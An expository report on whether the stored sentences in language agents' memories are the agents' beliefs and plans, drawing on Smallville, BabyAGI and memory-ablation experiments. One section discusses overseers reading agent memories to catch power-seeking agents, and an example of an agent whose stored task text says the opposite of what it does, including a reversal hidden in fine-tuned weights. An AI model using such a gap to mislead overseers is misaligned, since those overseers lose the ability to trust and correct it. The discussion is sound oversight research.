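# Whether sentences in a language agent's memory count as the agent's own beliefs and plans

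## What does a language agent store, and how is it used?

A language agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to decide what to do and keeps written notes from one decision to the next. The notes are ordinary sentences that anyone can read. One might record that the refrigerator is empty, and another that the agent will spend the afternoon decorating a cafe. Early language agents from 2023 include AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager.

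The sentences in a language agent's memory look much like beliefs and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that they are the agent's own beliefs and plans. A more cautious reader might treat them only as evidence of what the agent believes, or as a tool it consults, the way a forgetful person consults a diary. Which view is right depends partly on who writes a sentence and what happens to it afterwards.

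### A model without a memory

A large language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes which token is likely to come next. Repeating that step produces a sentence or an essay. The weights are set by training. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, engineers specify an objective function, a mathematical measure of success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network scores better on it. For a language model, the measure is at first how well it predicts text.

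A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its context, the text it receives, changes from one use to the next. Both contribute to an answer. In one simulation, a character called Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. That detail came from the model's training, which had covered the eighteenth-century author of the same name.

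Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, so they retain nothing from a conversation. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, calls plain models "essentially stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the program around the model resends the conversation so far with every new message. A new session starts without that text. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares the plain model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who can learn nothing new. Such a person could do simple office tasks from written instructions but would never get better at them.

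The scaffold makes up for this. It is ordinary program code that stores text, fetches it, places it in the context and carries out whatever action the model's output describes. Trott wants people to distinguish the model from the software around it when they credit either with an ability. If a model does sums correctly because it is connected to a calculator, it doesn't follow that language models are good at sums. Similarly, a model on its own can't recall last Tuesday's conversation, but an agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold and stored text, may be able to.

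### From observation to action

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is the system described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), in which 25 characters live in Smallville, a game town in the style of The Sims. The characters ran on the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, which has long since been overtaken, but the system's design is simple and the researchers described each step. They say that a character goes somewhere or does something only as shorthand, and they liken the characters to animated Disney figures rather than to genuine agents. This report uses the same shorthand.

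Each character starts as a paragraph that the researchers wrote. The scaffold splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory. So John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, starts his first morning with a stored sentence that he thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man, though nothing in the simulation has led him to that opinion.

From then on, the scaffold adds observations. At each time step, the game server sends a character's memory whatever is within that character's visual range, in entries such as "Maria Lopez is studying for a Chemistry test while drinking coffee." All entries go into one long list, the memory stream, which records each entry's text, when it was created and when it was last accessed. The list soon outgrows the context, and Park and colleagues note that the full list could distract the model even if it fit. So a retrieval function picks a few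 entries for each decision.

Agents that stored only observations made shallow choices. When a student named Klaus was asked to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because they ran into each other most often. The researchers therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a game day, the scaffold gives the model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for the three most salient questions that those entries could answer. The scaffold then retrieves entries for each question and prompts the model for general insights, with the numbers of the entries that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification "(because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The scaffold stores that sentence in the stream with pointers to its evidence, and later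 reflections can build on it. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

The model also writes the agent's plans. From a summary of the character and of the previous day, it drafts the coming day in five to eight broad chunks, then divides these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Each entry has a place, a starting time and a duration. Without a plan, a model prompted moment by moment for Klaus's next action would have him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

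Plans sit in the same stream as observations and reflections, and retrieval can return any mixture of the three. Plans differ from the other two in how they are used later. At each time step, the scaffold gives the model new observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should continue the existing plan or react. For example, John is home early from work and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The scaffold retrieves John's memories about Eddy, has the model summarise them, and adds the summary to the context along with the time, John's status and the new observation. The model's output suggests that John might ask Eddy about his music composition. The scaffold then has the model rewrite John's plan from that moment on and generate the conversation.

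Before a character moves, the model produces a sentence about what the character is doing, and the scaffold prompts the model to choose a suitable location from the places the character knows. Conventional game software then finds the path and moves the figure along it. Nearby characters receive the action as an observation, and the loop starts again.

### How sentences compete for a place in the context

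The retrieval function gives every entry in the stream a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. The model rates the importance of each new entry with a whole number from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). It gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embedding vectors of the entry and the current query. Embedding vectors are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are similar in meaning.

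These quantities have different scales, so the scaffold rescales each one. It subtracts the lowest value among the entries and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The scaffold then adds the highest-scoring entries to the context until it is full.

In an illustration in *Generative Agents*, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, answers the question "What are you looking forward to the most right now?" Suppose three sentences in her memory are candidates for retrieval. The numbers below are invented, and arrows lead from each raw value to the rescaled one.

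| Stored sentence | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe | 40 | 0.818 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.85 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Isabella is ordering decorations for the party | 10 | 0.951 → 0.75 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.80 → 0.8 | 2.05 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.60 → 0 | 1.00 |

If there is room for two sentences, the model reads the ones about the party and the decorations, but not the one about the refrigerator. If there is room for only one, it reads the sentence about the decorations, because the party sentence, which states the plan, scores 0.05 points lower. The party sentence remains in the file but does not affect this answer.

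Retrieving a sentence also makes it more likely to be retrieved again, because its age is counted from its last retrieval. Suppose the agent retrieves the party and decorations sentences, and the same question comes up an hour later. Those two sentences are now one hour old, and the refrigerator sentence is two hours old. The party sentence scores 3.00, the decorations sentence 2.30 and the refrigerator sentence 0. Rescaling across only three entries exaggerates the effect, which would be milder in a stream of hundreds.

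### One sentence about a party

Before the simulation started, the researchers wrote into Isabella's memory an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe on February 14th, from 5 to 7 p.m. No other character knew about it.

Park's (2024) lecture slides, *Architecting Generative Agents*, give a simplified example of how such a sentence is used. Someone asks Isabella what she is excited about. Retrieval returns the sentence that she is planning the party, along with notes on ordering decorations and researching ideas. With these in its context, the model can produce a plan (decorate the cafe later this afternoon) and an action (head to the grocery store for supplies), which sends her figure walking across the map.

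In the simulation, Isabella invited friends and customers to the party as she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria agreed to help. Maria's starting description mentioned a crush on Klaus, and that night she asked him to go with her. The memory stream of each invited character recorded the invitation, so that character could tell others about the party without Isabella.

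By the end, twelve characters besides Isabella had heard about the party, and Park and colleagues traced each one's knowledge to a particular conversation in that character's memory stream. Five of the twelve came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited conflicts when interviewed (Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show), and four expressed interest but had made no plan to attend. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini simplify the episode in *AI Wellbeing*, where Isabella invites every resident of the town. It would take an experiment to find out how much of her behaviour came from the stored sentence and how much the model would have supplied for any cafe owner in mid-February.

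### Memory files, summaries and task lists

Agents that do real work store different things from a game character, but the same principle applies. Herd distinguishes three ways of adding memory to a model. The first is managing the context, for instance by replacing a long history with a summary of the task's current state. The second is retrieval from an outside store, as in Smallville. The third is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights and leaves no readable sentences.

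OpenAI's ChatGPT has combined the first two kinds. A user named Raphael Roche, commenting under Herd's post, described a memory file that the model mostly writes but the user can edit, clear or switch off. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the system to draw on a user's other sessions. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern concluded from users' experiments that this worked by ordinary retrieval plus a written summary of the user. He reasoned that retraining the model on each user should have produced vaguer, partial recall, but the program either recalled a fact from another session or didn't. Although this is an outsider's inference, it is a sensible one.

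Agents built for programming and other long jobs commonly keep a task list too. The model writes down the steps and marks them off, and the scaffold returns the list to the context as the work proceeds. Herd suspects that models struggle with long assignments partly because they lose track of which subtasks they have finished.

This text comes from several sources. Developers write standing instructions and, in Smallville, the characters' life stories. Users can add instructions too. A Smallville user could also speak as a character's "inner voice". When that voice told John that he would run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The scaffold and its surroundings supply observations. The model writes the reflections, summaries, plans and task lists, and most of a memory file like ChatGPT's. A first-person sentence may therefore have come from someone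 other than the agent.

Psychologists' categories of memory don't fit these stores neatly. Trott, following a framework by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, likens a retrieval store to semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of the world. Herd likens it to episodic memory, the record of particular experiences. Smallville's stream holds both kinds of entry in one list.

### Belief, desire and intention

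Philosophers call believing, wanting and intending propositional attitudes. Each is a stance towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that there will be a party on Friday. Someone who believes a proposition takes it to be true, and someone who desires it wants it to be true. An intention, unlike a desire, settles what a person is going to do. Someone can want to spend Friday evening both at the party and at home, but can't sensibly intend both.

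Many philosophers define beliefs and desires by their functional role, meaning what typically causes them and what they cause in turn. Seeing rain causes the belief that it is raining, which causes a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote similar definitions from Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, and both refer to action, so a single sentence in a file could hardly be a belief without a system around it that acts.

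People also hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. But a judgment happens at a particular time, as when someone is asked for the capital, thinks "Paris" and answers. An agent's stored sentences seem closer to background beliefs while they are in the file, and seem to become candidates for judgments only once the model processes them in its context.

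A language agent may not use a relevant record even when its memory contains one. Tom, a character in Smallville, had a record in his memory stream of hearing about Isabella's party. When the researchers asked him about it, retrieval returned a different entry, about his plan to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party. He replied, "I'm actually not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party," but added that he needed to talk to her about the election there, if one was happening.

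## What is the argument that stored sentences are beliefs and plans?

Tom had a record of Isabella's party in his memory stream, yet he answered that he wasn't sure there would be one. An agent can evidently have a sentence on file without always behaving like someone who believes it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini nonetheless think that having the sentence on file is the best candidate for having the belief. Their reasoning comes down to three steps:

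1. What makes a state a belief, a desire or a plan is its functional role, that is, its typical causes and effects.
2. The architecture of a language agent gives some of its stored sentences those roles.
3. Those sentences therefore are the agent's beliefs, desires and plans, or at least realise them.

Philosophers call the first step functionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on it in *AI Wellbeing*, but they also examine theories that start from behaviour, such as Daniel Dennett's and the dispositionalists', and Jerry Fodor's theory of inner representations. They conclude that almost all of these allow language agents to have beliefs.

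For the second step, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point to the loop from observation to action, in which stored observations and goals shape the agent's plans and the plans guide what it does. This is much like folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, think that desires also influence what people pay attention to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find a counterpart in Smallville, where a character's goals help decide whether a new observation deserves attention.

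Functionalists disagree about how to understand the word "realise" in the third step. A brick that holds a door open is a doorstop because of what it does there. The doorstop could be the brick itself, or being a doorstop could be a more abstract condition that this brick happens to meet. Similarly, a belief might be the stored sentence itself or a condition that the agent meets by having the sentence in its memory.

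### When does an agent believe that P?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent believes a proposition P when its memory stream contains a declarative sentence whose content is P. On their proposal, to desire that P is to have a declarative sentence there whose content is *You desire that P*. They offer no such formula for plans, but they write in their safety paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, that one can determine an agent's plans by looking at the sentences in its memory.

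On this account, a belief is a state of the agent. The sentence "The refrigerator is empty" counts as Isabella's belief only if it is in her memory, where her model can read it and her actions can depend on it. Appearing on a researcher's screen is not enough.

The formulas fit Smallville's sentences only loosely. John Lin's file records that he *thinks* Sam Moore is a kind man. Taken literally, that sentence is about John, so by the first formula, John believes that he thinks Sam is kind, which isn't quite the same as believing that Sam is kind. Isabella's file records that she is planning a party, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the party as their example of a desire. And since "You desire that P" is itself a declarative sentence, any agent that desires something by the second formula also believes, by the first, that it desires it, whereas people can want things without realising it.

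The memory stream also keeps entries that are out of date, so after someone goes shopping it may contain both "The refrigerator is empty" and "The refrigerator is full". A defender can answer that each entry has a timestamp, so the agent believes the refrigerator was empty at nine and full at noon. That seems fair, and similar answers would probably deal with John and Isabella. But each answer adds something that a person has to know, besides the words in the file, to work out what the agent believes.

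### Three claims

The conclusion of the argument contains or suggests three separate claims:

- **(a)** The agent has beliefs and plans.
- **(b)** These beliefs and plans are the stored sentences.
- **(c)** Reading the sentences is enough to know what the agent believes and plans.

Claim (b) requires claim (a), but (a) could be true without (b). For example, Isabella's plan to hold a party might consist in her whole pattern of behaviour, and the sentence in her file might only be good evidence of it. Claim (b) could be true without (c) if a reader needed more information to interpret the sentences, or if the agent also had beliefs that no sentence recorded. Claim (c) could also be true without (b), just as a reader can learn everything a person intends from an honest and thorough diary even though the diary only describes those intentions.

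If language agents have no beliefs, (c) can survive only in a weaker form, in which the agent acts as if it had beliefs and the sentences show what it will do. This weaker form is enough for the safety paper. In the abstract of the version they posted on the Alignment Forum, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that language agents have beliefs and desires. In the journal version, they write that the agents "function as though" they have them, and they explain in a note that none of the paper's arguments depend on genuine mental states. They add in the note that they are sympathetic to the stronger view, but they leave two matters open. One is whether language agents can respond to reasons. The other is whether language agents can imitate the connection that the philosopher Timothy Schroeder draws between desire and learning from reward.

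Claim (c) matters for safety because an overseer who could learn an agent's plans by reading its memory could stop a dangerous agent before it acted. In an illustrative calculation, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower their estimate of the chance that an AI system's pursuit of power would permanently disempower humanity from 40% to 4%, because dangerous agents with readable memories are easier to detect and disable. That reduction has no basis if (c) is false even in its as-if form.

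### Three ways to specify a role

Functionalists agree that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, but they specify the job differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss three versions of functionalism, and their case that stored sentences are beliefs and plans is stronger on some than on others.

In papers from 1960 and 1967, Hilary Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of a Turing machine that describes how its mind works. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a table of rules that gives an output and a next state for every combination of present state and input. A turnstile has a very short table. If it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. If it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. These rules define what it is to be locked, whether the turnstile is steel or wood.

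A language agent is a program running on a computer, so some enormous table describes it too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude only that Putnam's view doesn't rule out such an agent having beliefs. His view also supports claim (a) more than claim (b), because each state in his table is a state of the whole system, and one sentence in a file is a small part of that state.

David Lewis, in 1972, took the job description from the platitudes of folk psychology, the things about the mind that nearly everyone accepts. Two of them might be that seeing rain makes people believe it is raining, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry take umbrellas. Lewis's method replaces the mental terms with variables:

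> There are states *x* and *y* such that seeing rain tends to cause *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. The belief that it is raining is whatever state turns out to be *x*, and the desire to stay dry is whatever turns out to be *y*. A serious attempt would include all the platitudes, so that few states could fit by accident.

In a language agent, the sentences in the memory file are the obvious candidates for *x*. When the agent observes rain, it stores "It is raining" in memory. It then retrieves that sentence along with one about staying dry, and the model writes a plan that includes an umbrella. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that Lewis's view supports their conclusion "more or less directly", because designers made the stored sentences to work as the platitudes describe.

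Whatever the designers intended, the stored sentences count as beliefs only if they do what beliefs do. Another platitude is that someone who has heard about a party will say so when a friend asks, and Tom did not. A defender can reply that people forget things, and that a state can be a belief if it fits most of the platitudes. A harder difficulty is that something else fits the two platitudes above as well as the stored sentence does. When the model reads "It is raining", the words produce a pattern of activity in the network, and that pattern also results from the rain and leads to the umbrella. To favour the stored sentence, one would need platitudes about how beliefs persist between uses, since the activity is gone once the model has produced its answer.

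Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role it plays in the scientific study of human cognition. If psychologists found that human beliefs combine, change and fade in ways that entries in a text file don't, a psychofunctionalist could deny that the entries are beliefs, even if they fitted the platitudes about belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this version of functionalism may exclude language agents. They mention the objection, discussed by Ned Block in 1978, that it is chauvinistic because it would deny beliefs to any creature, however clever, whose mind worked differently from a human one. The objection is a good reason not to require a close match with human psychology, but it doesn't establish which features of human belief an agent can lack and still have beliefs.

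### Wishful mnemonics

The second step of the argument may seem to depend on labels. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent as having files that record its beliefs and desires, and as adding summaries of its observations to its beliefs. Anyone who accepts that description has already accepted the conclusion. The safety paper uses the more careful wording that sentences "play the roles of" beliefs.

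The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about such descriptions in 1976. He called them "wishful mnemonics", names for code that describe what the programmer hopes it will do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even though researchers often say they use them only as shorthand.

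Engineers still choose such names. *Memory as Belief* (2026) presents a method for agents that improve with experience. Its prompt has the model compare successful and failed attempts at a task and extract reusable rules, calculation procedures, checks and warnings about pitfalls. The model might write, for example, "Check the units before dividing." This is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so it can't be a belief under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's formula.

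McDermott's renaming test gives a mixed result for language agents. If someone renames the file of beliefs "G0034" in the scaffold's code, where the model never sees the name, the agent will behave just as before, so the old name was no evidence that the file held beliefs. But if someone replaces Isabella's sentence about the party with "G0034", the model no longer gets that information about the party. The words of stored sentences affect what the agent does because the model reads them, whereas the program in McDermott's example didn't read its own labels. His warning therefore applies more to the names people give an agent's parts than to the sentences stored in them. To count as a belief, though, a sentence has to affect behavior in the right way. A page from a novel would also affect the agent's behavior if the scaffold put it in the context, and nobody would call that page a belief.

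Experimenters can test what a component does without relying on its name. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with a component called *Belief*, which records what the agent has seen and tracks where unseen objects might be. A second version, called *Memory*, keeps the same record of past observations but doesn't track where unseen objects might be. In tests with agents built on the Llama and Qwen models in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, *Belief* consistently did better than *Memory*.

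This shows that information about what remains possible helps an agent decide, and the result would be the same if the components were called G0034 and G0035. It is also relevant to a gap in the original argument, which is that people hold beliefs with more or less confidence, while a sentence is either in the file or not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that a model which can rate a memory's importance could also rate how probable a stored sentence is. *Belief* shows that an agent can keep and use a record of its uncertainty, whatever the record is called. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats the wider question of what memory does for an agent's cognitive status as a matter of theory because little evidence is available.

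McDermott also criticised researchers for assuming that their problems would be over if the parts of a program could talk to each other in natural language, according to Ireson-Paine. Ireson-Paine's summary, which has the same title as McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, was written 33 years later, and he suspected that far fewer people still made this mistake. The parts of a language agent do exchange English sentences, so what this achieves is now a practical question.

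### The reversed task list

A stored sentence might influence an agent and still mislead anyone who reads it. One reader of the safety paper made this point online with an altered version of BabyAGI, which keeps its tasks in a queue. The altered program stores the opposite of each task and reverses the text again when it takes the task out. If it is told to write a poem, it stores an instruction not to write the poem, then writes the poem anyway. Someone who looked only at the queue would think the program planned the opposite of what it does. The reader concluded that data written in English needn't correspond to what the words say.

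The two philosophers accepted the example. They replied that they had claimed only that each agent has a translation function, a rule that gives the meaning of any stored sentence for that agent, and that people can recover this rule from the agent's architecture. They had never claimed that text plays the same role in every architecture. For an ordinary agent, the rule leaves the sentence as it is. For the altered BabyAGI, it adds a negation, so the stored instruction not to write the poem amounts to a plan to write it.

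This reply preserves claim (b), but the "content" of a sentence in the formula for belief can no longer be its ordinary English meaning. Claim (c) must also change, because reading the sentences is enough only for someone who also knows the translation function.

In the BabyAGI example, a programmer could find that function by reading a few lines of code. But suppose engineers instead leave BabyAGI's code alone and fine-tune its model until it does the opposite of every task it reads. If the queue contains an instruction not to write a poem, the scaffold passes it on unchanged, and the model writes a poem. The queue and the behaviour are the same as before, but the code now looks like an ordinary agent's. The reversal is in the model's weights, among billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

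A defender could rightly say that the weights are part of the architecture, so the translation function still exists. But people were supposed to be able to recover that function, and the only practical way to do so here is to watch what the agent does with various instructions. An overseer would then be using the agent's behaviour to find out what its sentences mean, whereas (c) was attractive because the overseer could use the sentences to predict the behaviour. Past behaviour can still be a guide, as long as the model treats new sentences as it treated the old ones.

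A model trained on human writing presumably handles the words "party" and "not" much as people do, which is a good reason to expect most agents' translation functions to stay close to plain English. But this reason comes from the model's training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the agent's architecture enforces the functional roles of its beliefs and desires. This is only partly true of the scaffold. The scaffold's code determines when a sentence enters the file, how it scores in retrieval and whether it reaches the context, but the model's weights largely determine its effect after that.

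Small departures from a sentence's plain English meaning are more likely than a complete reversal. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents aren't "normal agents", partly because slight changes in wording can lead to very different outputs. They add that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and that a piece of text may have less influence as the context fills up. Their position paper draws on other people's findings, many from 2023, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in current models.

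Some of this is compatible with the translation function. A functional role concerns what a state *typically* causes, which leaves room for some randomness, and what people do with a belief also depends on what else they have in mind. Sensitivity to wording is more of a problem. "The party starts at 5 p.m." and "The party starts at 17:00" have the same content, so a translation function should map both to the same belief. If an agent arrived on time with the first sentence in its file but missed the party with the second, that belief couldn't explain the difference. Wording sometimes confuses people too, so a few such failures would prove little. But if they were common, an overseer could translate every sentence in the file correctly and still be unable to predict what the agent would do.

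## Do stored sentences change what an agent does?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works only if the sentences in Isabella's memory affect her behaviour. An overseer who hopes to predict her behaviour by reading those sentences needs the same thing to be true. The weaker view that the sentences are a diary she consults also assumes that consulting it makes some difference to what she does.

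To test whether a stored plan affects what an agent does, an experimenter has to change the plan and leave everything else alone. Watching Isabella prepare for her party isn't enough, since the model might have had any cafe owner do the same in mid-February.

### Changing one sentence

To test whether a stored sentence changes what an agent does, an experimenter makes copies of the agent at one moment that have the same model, surroundings and other memories but differ in that sentence. The experimenter then runs each copy many times and counts how often it takes each action. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses such comparisons to decide which memories to give an agent, comparing the model's behaviour with a candidate memory, without it, and with an altered version of it.

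Here is how the test might go for Isabella, with 100 runs of each version. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence in Isabella's memory | Runs in which she buys party decorations | Runs in which she invites people to a poetry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe | 82 | 0 |
| No sentence | 30 | 1 |
| Isabella is planning a poetry reading at Hobbs Cafe | 33 | 74 |
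| The library closes at six | 31 | 0 |

The party sentence raises the purchase rate from 30 percent, which the model produces anyway for a cafe owner in February, to 82 percent. The library sentence is a control for the possibility that any extra line of text would have the same effect. The poetry reading version is the most informative because Isabella's behaviour changes in a way that fits the meaning of the new sentence.

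The experimenter needs many runs because a model can produce different actions from the same context. With *n* runs of each version, and purchases in proportions *p₁* and *p₂* of them, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n* )

which here comes to about 6 points. Twice that is the usual margin of error, so the true effect probably lies between 40 and 64 points. With only five runs of each version, the margin would be more than 50 points, and the result would be nearly worthless.

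Real agents vary enough between runs for this to matter. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, reran an agent without memory on tasks it had solved in at least two of three attempts. It failed 9.7% of the time. Someone who had added a note before the rerun could easily have blamed the note for those failures.

A result of no difference also needs careful interpretation. The scaffold may never have retrieved the sentence, as happened with Tom's record of the party, in which case the experiment tested the retrieval function rather than the model. Or other entries may carry the same information. If the experimenter deletes Isabella's plan but leaves the sentence about ordering decorations for the party, the model can infer the rest. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares research on memory in brains and in language models, lists deleting one complete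 memory without changing related knowledge as an unsolved problem for both, though a text file is much easier to edit than a brain.

### A secret word

A note should matter most when the model has no other way to get the information. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the other player guesses it letter by letter. A model hosting the game can pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but ordinary chat programs discard that reasoning after each reply, so the model can no longer see the word on its next turn.

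Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by ZZ, and both "jazz" and "fuzz" fit everything so far. The player guesses J. The host must fill in the first blank if the word is "jazz" but not if it is "fuzz". A host whose reply depends only on the public conversation is equally likely to fill in the blank in either case, so it can't be reliably right in both. Baldelli and colleagues use this argument to prove that no such agent can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model that always picked "jazz" could play consistently without a note, because its weights would in effect hold the word.

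To test real models, the researchers let a scripted player take four turns and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the player asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, the player asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. An agent passed if it had kept the word out of the conversation, said yes to the word it revealed and said no to the rest. In a companion task, the agent played a patient with a hidden illness, and the player asked about symptoms.

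Some agents also had a private block of text that the scaffold put back into the context on every turn. The block had one section for goals and plans, one for facts, and one for inferences, and was usually under 100 tokens long. In the version with notes, the scaffold made the model rewrite the whole block after every reply. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each agent passed.

| Task and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
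|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The Hangman results are very clear. Without notes, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another copy, while GPT-OSS 120B often accepted several. The illness results are more uneven. Qwen3 32B hardly improved with notes, and it often named the illness in the conversation, which counted as a failure.

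Four existing memory systems, which retrieve notes from past conversation, passed between 0% and 14% of the Hangman runs. Baldelli and colleagues explain that these systems are good at recalling what has appeared in a conversation, but the secret never appeared there. Results were also worse when the model could choose when to update its private notes than when the scaffold required updates. With that choice, Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of its Hangman runs.

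Baldelli and colleagues gave some agents a notebook and withheld it from others. Changing "jazz" to "fuzz" in the notebook and checking whether the answers followed would have tested the effect of a single sentence more directly, but they didn't do this. Still, the results from the agents without notes show that the public conversation wasn't enough to determine the word. It is hard to see how the agents with notes could have done so well without reading the word there and answering accordingly.

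### Records and lessons

An agent that cleans a simulated kitchen or shops on a website has more information to use, because its model was trained on text about kitchens and websites and it can observe the current room or page. Many such agents also keep a memory of earlier attempts, either as full records of what they observed and did or as short lessons drawn from those records. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered both kinds of memory and measured how well the agents then performed.

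The researchers used four existing designs for agents that learn from experience, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles and science questions to household chores and web shopping. They emptied the records, put their steps in random order, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced the text with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols. For example, one lesson told the agent to look up an exact name when search results were ambiguous, and they replaced it with "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

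Changing the records often lowered success rates sharply. In simulated household tasks, Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with an intact memory, but only 47.8% of the time when irrelevant records replaced the reference examples. Shuffling the steps in records of the agents' own earlier work lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Changing the lessons usually had much less effect. Qwen3-235B still succeeded 77.6% of the time when meaningless symbols replaced them. The researchers found the same contrast in small and large models.

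The agents may have neglected the lessons because they had the records. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained. Isabella's experiment includes the sentence about the library to detect this kind of effect.

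These are success rates, though, and an agent's behaviour can change while its success rate stays the same. If a lesson helps with ten tasks and spoils ten others, removing it leaves the score unchanged. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a lesson that did harm. A customer asked what refund to expect on a cancelled order. With lessons in its context, the agent cited in its written reasoning a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent reported $2,126.32 and failed the task. Without lessons, it opened the details of a different order and correctly reported $365.42. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action, but here the action is at least consistent with the lesson.

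Lee and colleagues looked for such cases more systematically. They collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and judged why. It attributed 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong. For example, according to one stored lesson, a task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp. The agent followed the lesson and stopped too early, although the record the lesson was drawn from contradicted it. In other cases the agent misapplied a sound lesson or followed it when a better one was available.

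ReasoningBank was among the memory systems that produced these failures, so what the lessons said probably had some real effects that don't show up in the near-flat averages from Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But the judge reached each verdict by reading two transcripts. To confirm a verdict, someone would have to remove the suspect lesson and run the task again several times. The judge found no link to memory in the other 48% of failures, which is unsurprising when agents fail so often on a simple rerun.

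Full records may have a stronger effect because they serve as worked examples. A record of a successful attempt shows the model which commands work and in what order, and an agent could copy that pattern without treating the record as information about something that happened. Shuffling the steps would ruin the record as an example but leave most of its facts in place.

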